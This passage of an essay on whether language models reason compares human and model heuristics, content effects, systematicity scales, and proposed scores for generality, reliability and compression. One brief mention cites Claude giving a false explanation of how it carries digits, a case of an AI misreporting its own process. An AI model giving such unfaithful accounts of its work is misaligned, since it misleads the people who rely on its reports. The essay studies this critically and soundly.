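On average, validity raised acceptance by 32 percentage points and believability raised it by 47. The effect of validity was 46 points when the conclusion was unbelievable but only 18 when it was believable, as if people examined an argument mainly when they disliked its conclusion. Acceptance rates varied between experiments, and Lampinen and colleagues cite 90% for invalid arguments with believable conclusions. In 2010, Dube, Rotello and Heit proposed the milder interpretation that belief makes people more willing to answer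 "valid" without affecting how well they can tell valid from invalid arguments.

### Content effects in language models

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems, to avoid any that might have been in the models' training data, and gave them to nearly a thousand people and five models: Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and three versions of PaLM 2. On simple inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, both people and models were accurate, and content did not significantly affect their accuracy. On syllogisms, people and all five models did better when the logically correct answer agreed with common beliefs.

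In their selection task, everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. People as a group did not reliably beat that, even after the researchers offered a bonus for a correct answer. The slowest 15% did better than chance, but only on realistic rules. The models generally outperformed people. They too did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, although this difference was only marginally significant for two of the five models.

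The models also resembled people on individual problems, with more confidence on the simple inferences and syllogisms that people answered faster. But they made different mistakes on the selection task. People often chose the two cards the rule mentions, while the models did so less often and more often picked a card to which the rule does not apply, like the F. Some of that difference depended on how the researchers scored the models' answers.

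Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the shared bias. Models may copy mistakes from human-written text. Or people and models may learn separately that believable statements are usually true, which makes believability a useful guide in ordinary life and in predicting ordinary text. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Evidence from inside a model would help, and the syllogism circuit in GPT-2, which worked well on letters and less well on real words, provides a little.

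Those models are several generations old. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 people with a broad set of recent models on a game that separates gathering evidence from using it. One of four buttons is biased and shows red 90% of the time, while the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, though some are often unavailable, and then names the biased one. One red result from button A raises the probability that A is biased from 25% to 37.5%, and one green result lowers it to about 6%. An ideal player, who always presses the available button most likely to be biased, would win 67.8% of games.

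People and the best model, GPT-5 mini, both won about 61%, but their abilities differed. Several models that wrote long reasoning before answering drew conclusions from their evidence at least as well as people did, yet every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press. Extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor conclusions by an average of 10.9 percentage points, and the loss from poor choices of evidence by only 3.0. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had already seen.

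### Take-the-best

Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple heuristics can be rational, because in an uncertain world a rule that ignores information can do better than one that uses all of it. His best-known example is take-the-best, a method for judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants, which he published with Daniel Goldstein in 1996.

Take-the-best uses cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. The validity of a cue is

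v = R / (R + W)

where R is the number of pairs of cities in which the cue points to the larger one, and W the number in which it points to the smaller one. Pairs that the cue can't distinguish do not count. A person who recognises only one of the two cities picks that one. Otherwise the person goes through the cues in order of validity, stops at the first one that distinguishes the cities, and chooses the city it favours. If no cue does, the person guesses. Here are two invented cities, with validities from the original study:

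| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhibition site | 0.91 | no | no |
| Top-league football team | 0.87 | yes | no |
| On an intercity train line | 0.78 | no | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | no | yes |
| University | 0.71 | no | yes |

The exhibition cue doesn't distinguish the cities. The football cue favours A, so take-the-best selects A without using the train cue. Adding up the validities would give A 0.87 and B 2.26, so that method would select B.

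In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, which weighs every cue, on twenty real data sets. Regression was right slightly more often on the data used to set its weights, at 77% against 75%. On new cases take-the-best was right more often, at 71% against 68%, because regression had fitted some of its weights to chance patterns in the first sample.

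This defence does not easily extend to Llama3-8B. Take-the-best stops at one good reason, whereas the model's heuristic neurons all add their contributions. Subtracting 68 from 226 also involves no uncertainty, so a partial rule cannot outperform borrowing as it might on noisy data. Limited resources offer a better defence of the model, since a model that answers immediately must finish within a fixed number of layers. Gigerenzer does establish that someone who relies on a heuristic may be judging well, and it would be odd to say that such a person isn't reasoning at all.

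### The argument in premises

Critics who deny that models reason because they use heuristics may therefore be applying a standard that people would also fail. The charge can be set out like this:

1. People often reach conclusions by heuristics, and the content of a problem affects their answers.
2. People who do this are often still reasoning.
3. If a feature disqualifies one system from reasoning, it disqualifies every system that has it.
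4. So relying on heuristics does not, by itself, disqualify a language model.

The conclusion removes one reason to deny that models reason, but it is not evidence that they do. A defender of the classical view can avoid the conclusion by rejecting the second premise and saying that someone who picks the cards named in the rule is not reasoning at that moment. This position is consistent, but it excludes much of what people ordinarily call reasoning.

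Most of the support for the charge comes from three works. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) identifies a bias he calls anthropofabulation, in which people judge other systems against an inflated picture of human thought. One of his examples is choice blindness. In these experiments, people choose an option, the experimenter secretly gives them a different one, and most of them readily explain why they chose the one they were given. So false explanations of one's own behavior, such as Claude's report that it carries the 1, are not peculiar to machines. Buckner also distrusts the words "genuine" and "real" in phrases such as "real learning", because critics can redefine them whenever a system meets the last definition. He discusses vision and games and leaves language aside, so applying his paper to reasoning in language models goes beyond what he argued.

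Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, calls for tests that are fair to both humans and machines. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't understand gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. Their clumsiness hides what they know. Firestone cautions that a machine's errors may also hide its abilities, but he accepts that a fair test can confirm a difference. For example, certain image networks were still near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same after a million examples, while people learned the task from six.

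The third work, Millière and Rathkopf's *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), is closest to the present question. It describes "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks an ability because it succeeds by a different method from people. Millière and Rathkopf would call a model competent at addition if it had learned a general algorithm unlike the human one, but not if it consulted a giant lookup table, because it couldn't then handle new cases. Their argument defends unfamiliar methods only if they generalise, and the complaint about heuristic neurons is partly that nobody knows how far they do.

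Grzankowski and colleagues add a parallel from the study of human judgement. People sometimes rate "A and B" as more probable than "A" alone, although it cannot be. Psychologists conclude that people use a different heuristic in some contexts, not that they are unable to reason about probability. Anyone who infers from a model's isolated failures that it lacks an ability has to explain why the same inference is wrong for people.

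### People can also use the exact procedure

The most natural reply is that people can do more than apply heuristics. An adult who estimates 226 − 68 as 160 can also borrow twice on paper to get 158, explain each step to a child, and check the answer by adding 68 to it. On this reply, a heuristic counts as reasoning, or at least doesn't count against the person using it, if that person could use the actual algorithm instead.

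Requiring a reasoner to state the exact procedure seems too strict. In 1985 Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann studied five Brazilian children who sold goods in the street. The children solved 98% of the sums that came up at their stalls, but 37% of similar sums presented as plain written arithmetic. They worked out prices by grouping and repeated addition, which are sound methods, but an examiner who wanted school procedures would have thought them incompetent. The gap between their two scores also resembles Llama-3-8B's uneven results when the same multiplications are presented as equations, code and stories.

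Models can meet the demand as worded, since they can describe column subtraction and write a program for it, as the Tower of Hanoi replies showed for a different algorithm. But a description proves little if the model computes its answer in an unrelated way, as with Claude's account of carrying. When a person borrows on paper, the mark above the tens column changes the next digit they write. The reply is therefore strong against a model that answers in one pass and weaker against one whose written digits determine what it writes next. This dependence can be tested, and GPT-4's answers to the shift ciphers suggest that it can be weak.

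If a model writes a correct program and a computer runs it, the exact procedure certainly takes place, but outside the model. Similarly, a shopkeeper with a calculator no longer subtracts, but she still has to decide which numbers to enter and notice when the result makes no sense. Critics would have to direct their doubts about the model at its equivalent decisions.

Checking its answers could help even a model made of heuristics. If Llama3-8B's errors in addition and subtraction are independent, adding each answer back to the number subtracted would expose nearly all of its wrong subtractions. The check would miss a mistake that both operations share, such as misreading 68 as 86. People can miss repeated mistakes in the same way when they check a sum by doing it again.

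### Competence and performance

Another reply is that people who know how to subtract still make mistakes when they are tired or hurried, whereas a model's mistakes reveal that it never had the ability. Millière and Rathkopf object that researchers rarely apply this distinction between competence and performance in a model's favour. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, without mentioning knowledge, and performance as how closely its behaviour meets that standard.

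They argue that several things can hide a model's competence. The test may demand an extra skill. Asking a model which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is better English often gives worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences, because the question also requires it to judge grammar explicitly. People and models may also be tested under different conditions. In one comparison, people beat models on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions and practice, and models given a few examples did as well or better. A model may also have too little computation available. One experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before answering filled a gap in a sentence with "jars" after a few rounds and with the correct "glow sticks" after more.

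Their test for a fair excuse is whether the cause of a failure lies outside the parts that explain the system's successes. The results for arithmetic are mixed. Nikankin and colleagues traced Llama3-8B's errors mainly to heuristic neurons that support the right answer too weakly. The same neurons produce its right answers, so if this explanation is correct, the errors count against its competence. In the comparison of equations, code and word problems, the shared neurons could give the right answer but probably received the wrong input, so those errors are easier to excuse.

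People sometimes fail this test too. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will not improve with more time, because the procedure is wrong. On the selection task, mathematicians failed at least half the time, and a bonus made no significant difference to how Lampinen and colleagues' participants performed. Slips explain adults' occasional mistakes in sums, but they do not explain human errors in logic in general.

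The distinction matters more for models that write steps or use tools, because the same model can fail when it must answer immediately and succeed when it can write. Millière and Rathkopf treat the success as revealing a competence that the direct question concealed. One could also say that writing gives the model a competence it lacked, since the text stores results that a single pass cannot keep. The same choice arises for a person who multiplies six-digit numbers with a pencil, so anyone who credits the person with that ability should credit the model on the same terms. This argument applies only to models that succeed when they write. In the Apple study, models lost track of the Tower of Hanoi even though the prompt contained the algorithm and they had room left to write. A lack of computation does not obviously explain that failure.

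### Similar errors can have different causes

The remaining reply is that a shared pattern of errors does not show a shared process. A model might favour believable conclusions because it has read many people who did. Firestone argues that similar behaviour can come from different processes. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made this argument in 2023 against claims that image-recognition networks see as people do. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a blog post about their article, reports that they found the evidence "remarkably weak". *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* adds that a test that works for people may fail for AI systems, because they can pass it by memorising or finding shortcuts.

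This is a good reply to anyone who argues that models reason *because* they make human mistakes, and the different errors on the selection task support it. But the double-standard argument doesn't depend on human and model errors having a common cause. Its third premise covers any system that relies on heuristics, whatever they are and wherever they came from. To use the reply against the double-standard argument, a critic must identify something in the human process that makes human heuristics acceptable and show that models lack it.

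One possible difference between people and models is control over when to use heuristics. The children Siegler studied relied on memory for easy sums and counted when memory was likely to fail. Stating an algorithm or writing a program does not show that a model has this control, because a user can ask for either. Better evidence would be a model that answers 6 + 3 at once, writes out the columns for a long subtraction without being prompted, and returns to the columns when its check fails. The evidence from 2025 is discouraging, since the models in the Apple study wrote less as the puzzles approached the size at which their accuracy collapsed. Bubeck says that newer models do not have the problem behind those results, but success on such puzzles would not show whether they use shortcuts only when it is safe.

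## Graded accounts: scoring generality and reliability

On graded accounts, a system can reason to a greater or lesser degree, just as children differ in how well they control their shortcuts. A child who always counts when memory is likely to fail has better control than one who does so half the time.

Giving each system a profile, with a separate score for each property that matters, is more defensible than ranking all systems on one line, because the order depends on the measure. The simplest ranking would put a lookup table at the bottom, a bag of heuristics in the middle and an exact algorithm at the top. But a complete subtraction table is always right on the problems it stores, while Llama3-8B gets about 4% of its subtractions wrong, so the table is more accurate on those problems. It has no answer for problems outside its entries. When accuracy and generality are scored separately,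 the three kinds of system occupy different points that do not form a single line.

### Hadley's levels of systematicity

An early scale came out of the debate over Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, ranked networks by how far a new sentence could depart from the training sentences and still be handled correctly. A weakly systematic network can handle new combinations of words if each word has appeared in every position it can occupy. A quasi-systematic network can also handle a sentence inside a sentence, such as "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", but only if "Tom" has appeared as the object of a simple sentence, such as "Jane saw Tom". A strongly systematic network can handle a word in a position where it never appeared in training. The counterpart in subtraction would be solving 226 − 68 after seeing 68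 only to the left of a minus sign.

Hadley applied the scale to a 1990 network by St. John and McClelland, which learned to work out who did what to whom. Each sentence had one of ten nouns in each of two positions, one of ten verbs, and an active or passive form, so there were 2,000 possible sentences. The network trained on 1,750 of them and interpreted 97% of the other 250 correctly. Any given noun is in first position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. The training set would lack that noun in first position only if all 200 were among the 250 test sentences, which is extremely unlikely if the researchers chose the test sentences at random, as Hadley assumes. The 97% is therefore evidence only of weak systematicity.

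He argues that people are strongly systematic from an early age. In his example, a girl at the zoo hears her mother say "this is an otter" and soon says that this otter is chasing the other one, using the new word as the subject.

Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, soon met the strong standard with a network trained to rewrite "if p then q" as "not p, or q", and the reverse. With four letters and slightly longer formulas, there are 288 such inferences. The network learned from the 126 that do not contain the letter s, then got all 162 that do contain it right in each of five training runs. In a second test, closer to Hadley's definition, s appeared in training but never to the left of a connective, and the network again made no mistakes. In the first test, a separate network helped by giving s a code that marked it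 as the same kind of symbol as p, q and r. Niklasson and van Gelder defend this help by arguing that nobody could use an unknown word properly without knowing whether it was a noun or a verb.

Hadley's scale measures how new the test problems are, not how much the system can do, so a network that knows only four letters and one rule can reach the top level. Applying the scale requires knowing what was in the training data. Ordinary web text probably has every number up to 300 on both sides of a minus sign, so a language model's success on 226 − 68 is evidence of weak systematicity at most. To test for stronger systematicity, researchers need to control the training data or use invented words such as "wumpus".

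### Grading the evidence

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, distinguish three ways of getting an answer right. Memorisation reproduces text that the model has seen. Comprehension, in their sense, relies on learned associations. Asked where someone should go to be among people, a model can pick "populated areas" because the words are related. Reasoning is a search through intermediate states,

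s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, s_k = f_k(s_{k−1})

where x is the problem, the result so far determines the next operation f, and the search stops at the first state that meets a stopping condition. Column subtraction on paper fits this definition fairly well, since each column determines whether to borrow in the next and the process ends when the columns run out.

Nwadike and colleagues classify grokking as a special case of comprehension. Under their definition, the small network that adds modulo 113 comprehends but does not reason, even though it has a general procedure. They accept that reasoning can happen internally, but argue that a single pass through a network of fixed depth cannot carry out a search of unlimited length.

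Nwadike and colleagues propose grading the evidence about a model by level. At level 0, researchers report only final answers. At level 1, they also publish the model's intermediate steps without testing them. At level 2, they check whether the steps are correct. Researchers have traced Llama3-8B's immediate arithmetic neuron by neuron, but the evidence about it stays at level 0 because the scale covers only steps that a model writes out. Nwadike and colleagues say this restriction is practical because outsiders can't see the internal states of many leading models.

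### Generality

A score for generality can start from accuracy on a held-out set T, which contains problems unlike those in training. Writing A_T for that accuracy and c for the accuracy of random guessing,

G_T = (A_T − c) / (1 − c)

Correcting for chance matters on true-or-false questions, where guessing gets half the answers right. The BERT model trained on Rule-Priority logic problems scored 95.5% at depth 6 on its own kind of problem and 57.3% on the other kind. With c = 0.5, the corrected scores are 0.91 and 0.15, which better reflect how little carried over.

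For arithmetic, the test set T could contain larger numbers, longer calculations or the same problems in different words, and each kind of test needs its own score. The recurrent networks that Lake and Baroni trained on SCAN in 2018 got about 90% of the new "turn left" commands right but only about 1% of the new "jump" commands. Averaging the two would give a little under 50%, which is far from both results.

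The held-out set has to be new to the system. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school maths questions of a certain type and another that has seen 10,000. Another question of that type may require the first model to search, while the second may need only familiar associations. They recommend that benchmark makers release a program that generates fresh problems instead of a fixed list, which may have leaked into training text.

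### Reliability

Reliability concerns whether a system gives the same answer to equivalent problems. If a tester poses each of N problems in several versions,

R = (1/N) × (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N)

where a_j is the share of pairs of versions of problem j that get the same answer. Suppose a model answers 158 to "226 − 68 =", 158 to the same problem as code, and 168 to a story about apples. One pair out of three agrees, so a_j is 0.33. Consistency is not correctness, though. A child who never borrows, and answers 242 every time, has a perfect R.

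A model's accuracy in each format sets upper and lower limits on the share of problems it gets right in all of them. In the 2026 cross-format study, Llama-3-8B scored 75.4%, 96.9% and 65.3% on multiplication in three formats, so it got between 37.6% and 65.3% of the problems right in all three.

In longer calculations, small error rates build up. If each step is right with probability p and errors are independent, all n steps are right with probability pⁿ:

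| Steps | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

Two systems with almost the same accuracy on single steps can therefore differ greatly on long problems. Cutting the error rate per step by a factor of ten lets a system take about ten times as many steps before it becomes equally unreliable.

Independence between step errors is a strong assumption. Nwadike and colleagues propose two scores that reveal when it fails. The step validity rate (SVR) is the share of correct steps in each solution, averaged over solutions. The verified solution rate (VSR) is the share of solutions in which every step is correct. Take 100 solutions of 100 steps each, with 100 wrong steps in total. The SVR is 0.99 however the mistakes are distributed. The VSR is 0 if each solution contains one mistake, 0.99 if all the mistakes are in one solution,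 and about 0.37 if errors are independent.

Some guarantees don't require the steps' errors to be independent. The chance that at least one step fails is never more than the sum of the chances that each fails, so if each of n steps is right with probability p, all of them are right with probability at least 1 − n(1 − p). Two rules with 90% accuracy then give at least 80%, the figures Valiant uses to illustrate how a guarantee can still hold when rules are chained. He adds the condition that the mix of cases stays fairly stable. For 100 steps, the lower bound is 0.90 when p is 0.999 but zero when p is 0.99.

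Checking steps has two drawbacks as a measure of reasoning. A model that writes "11 − 6 = 4" and then corrects it scores zero on the VSR for that solution, although catching mistakes is part of reasoning well. A model can also take correct steps that lead nowhere. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on a game in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target. In one training example, the target is 425 and the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. The solution starts by multiplying 6 by 75, abandons that attempt, and then finds 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425. A check of each calculation would pass the abandoned multiplication because its arithmetic is correct.

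The same study is a reason to be cautious about scoring a model's reliability from its internal states. By the end of an attempt, a simple classifier could use the model's activations to rank a successful attempt above a failed one about 94% of the time. But pushing the activations in the direction associated with success did not consistently improve the model's solutions.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* recommends two further scores. The intervention faithfulness rate measures how often deliberately changing a model's written steps changes its answer as expected. GPT-4 would probably score poorly on shift ciphers that encode common words. The anytime score is a model's average accuracy under several limits on the number of steps, so it should reward a model for stopping early on easy problems. A model that gets 20%, 60% and 80% right under three increasing limits scores about 0.53. But a lookup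 table that gives every correct answer immediately would score 1, so a high anytime score is evidence of efficient search only if there is other evidence that the model searches.

### Compression

Compression measures how many cases a system handles for each of its parts:

C = number of cases answered correctly / number of components used

A lookup table with one entry per problem has C = 1. There are 501,501 ordered pairs of non-negative integers with a sum of at most 1,000. Column addition, like column subtraction, needs only 200 digit cases, so it covers about 2,508 of those additions per case, and C grows as the numbers get longer. If the 3,200 top addition neurons in Llama3-8B handled all 501,501 additions, they would cover about 157 per neuron, the same ratio as for subtraction.

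That figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers from 0 to 300 to save computing, which makes 90,601 additions, or 28 per neuron. The model gets 97% of these right, which reduces the number to 27. The count of 3,200 neurons also leaves out others that were running. When the researchers fixed the weaker neurons in the later layers at their averages, they left the MLPs in the first sixteen layers, which contain about 229,000 neurons, running in full. Including all of them would lower even the figure of 157 to about two. Most of them may do nothing for addition, since about 1% of the neurons in the first MLP were enough, but nobody has an exact count.

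The number of neurons is also a poor measure of information. Each neuron in Llama3-8B has 12,288 weights, so 3,200 neurons have about 39 million, far more than the table has entries. But counting weights overstates the information used for addition, because the same weights also help with ordinary text and addition may not need their exact values. A better measure would compare the size of the table with the length of the shortest description of the neurons that still reproduces the model's answers.

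Unreliable rules also compress less, because an exact description must list their exceptions. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 bytes were enough to describe a neuron's condition and effect. The 3,200 descriptions would take 64,000 bytes, about a sixteenth of the million or so needed for the table. If the model got 3% of the additions wrong across the whole range, there would be some 15,000 exceptions. At six bytes each, these would add 90,000 bytes, and the full description would be only about 6.5 times shorter than the table.

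### Equal averages, different profiles

Two hypothetical systems show what an average leaves out. System A has 3,200 overlapping rules for numbers up to 1,000 and gives a problem the same answer however it is worded. System B borrows correctly in every column but randomly misreads a number one time in five.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, numbers up to 300 | 100% | 80% |
| Accuracy, numbers from 301 to 1,000 | 100% | 80% |
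| Accuracy, ten-digit numbers | 20% | 80% |
| Accuracy, word problems up to 300 | 100% | 80% |
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement between two wordings | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Subtractions up to 1,000 per rule | 157 | 2,508 |

B's agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the chance that it reads both versions correctly. This ignores the rare case in which it makes the same mistake twice.

The average accuracy of 80% doesn't show which system suits a given use or what kind of errors it makes. A is the better choice for a shop that only handles small numbers. If B makes five independent attempts and the majority decides, it is right about 94% of the time, while A would repeat its ten-digit mistakes at every attempt. B's errors look like slips in carrying out a procedure, while A seems to fail on problems its rules don't cover.

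### Objections to grading

A critic can say that if reasoning comes in degrees, every system reasons a little. A worse problem is that very simple systems can score highly. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees follows a general rule, does so consistently, and needs only one component. Within their domains, the thermostat and a pocket calculator would both get excellent scores on all three dimensions. One reply is that a profile should also record how wide the domain is. Another is to grade only systems that meet an entry condition, such as the search that *Measuring AI Reasoning* requires or the beliefs that Boghossian and Broome require. The second reply is more convincing, but it implies that grading alone doesn't settle what reasoning is.

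Combining the dimensions into a single score also requires weights. A's generality score, averaged over the three held-out sets (larger numbers, ten-digit numbers and word problems), is 0.73, and B's is 0.80. Their reliability scores are 1.00 and 0.64. With equal weights A leads by 0.87 to 0.72, and B overtakes it only if generality counts for more than about 84% of the total. Nothing about the systems determines the right weight. Niklasson and van Gelder take a similar view of their own six-level alternative to Hadley's scale, since they think no hierarchy is the true one, though some are clearer and more useful. Some comparisons need no weights. Column subtraction without slips, for example, ranks above a table because it is at least as good on every dimension. Ranking a table against a bag of heuristics is harder, since the table is more accurate on its own entries and the bag is more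 compact.

Classical theorists instead object that averages hide the failures they care about. Two systems that each make 50 mistakes on 1,000 subtractions are both 95% accurate, even if one spreads its mistakes evenly over all the problems and the other makes all of them on the 100 problems whose results end in 9. Only the second has the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn said minds do not have. Reporting the lowest accuracy in any group of problems would expose this gap, because the second system gets only 50% of the problems with results ending in 9 right.

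This remedy works only if the tester groups problems by their last digit. Grouping them by the size of the first number would hide the gap again. If any set of problems may count as a group, every imperfect system scores zero on some group, because the problems it gets wrong form one. The tester therefore needs a principled way to group problems, and the classical view provides one by grouping problems that the same rule should solve. A graded account that gives weight to gaps therefore relies on part of the theory it was meant to replace.

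Users may still need a threshold, because a bookkeeper has to decide whether to rely on a system. The threshold can be set for the task instead of for reasoning in general. If the bookkeeper wants at least 95% of calculations to be free of errors, a system that gets 99.5% of steps right is good enough for ten-step calculations, where 95.1% would be error-free, but not for hundred-step ones, where 60.6% would be. To be 95% confident that a system makes fewer than one mistake in a thousand steps, a tester needs about 3,000 independent steps in a row without an error, taken from the kind of calculation the bookkeeper will use.
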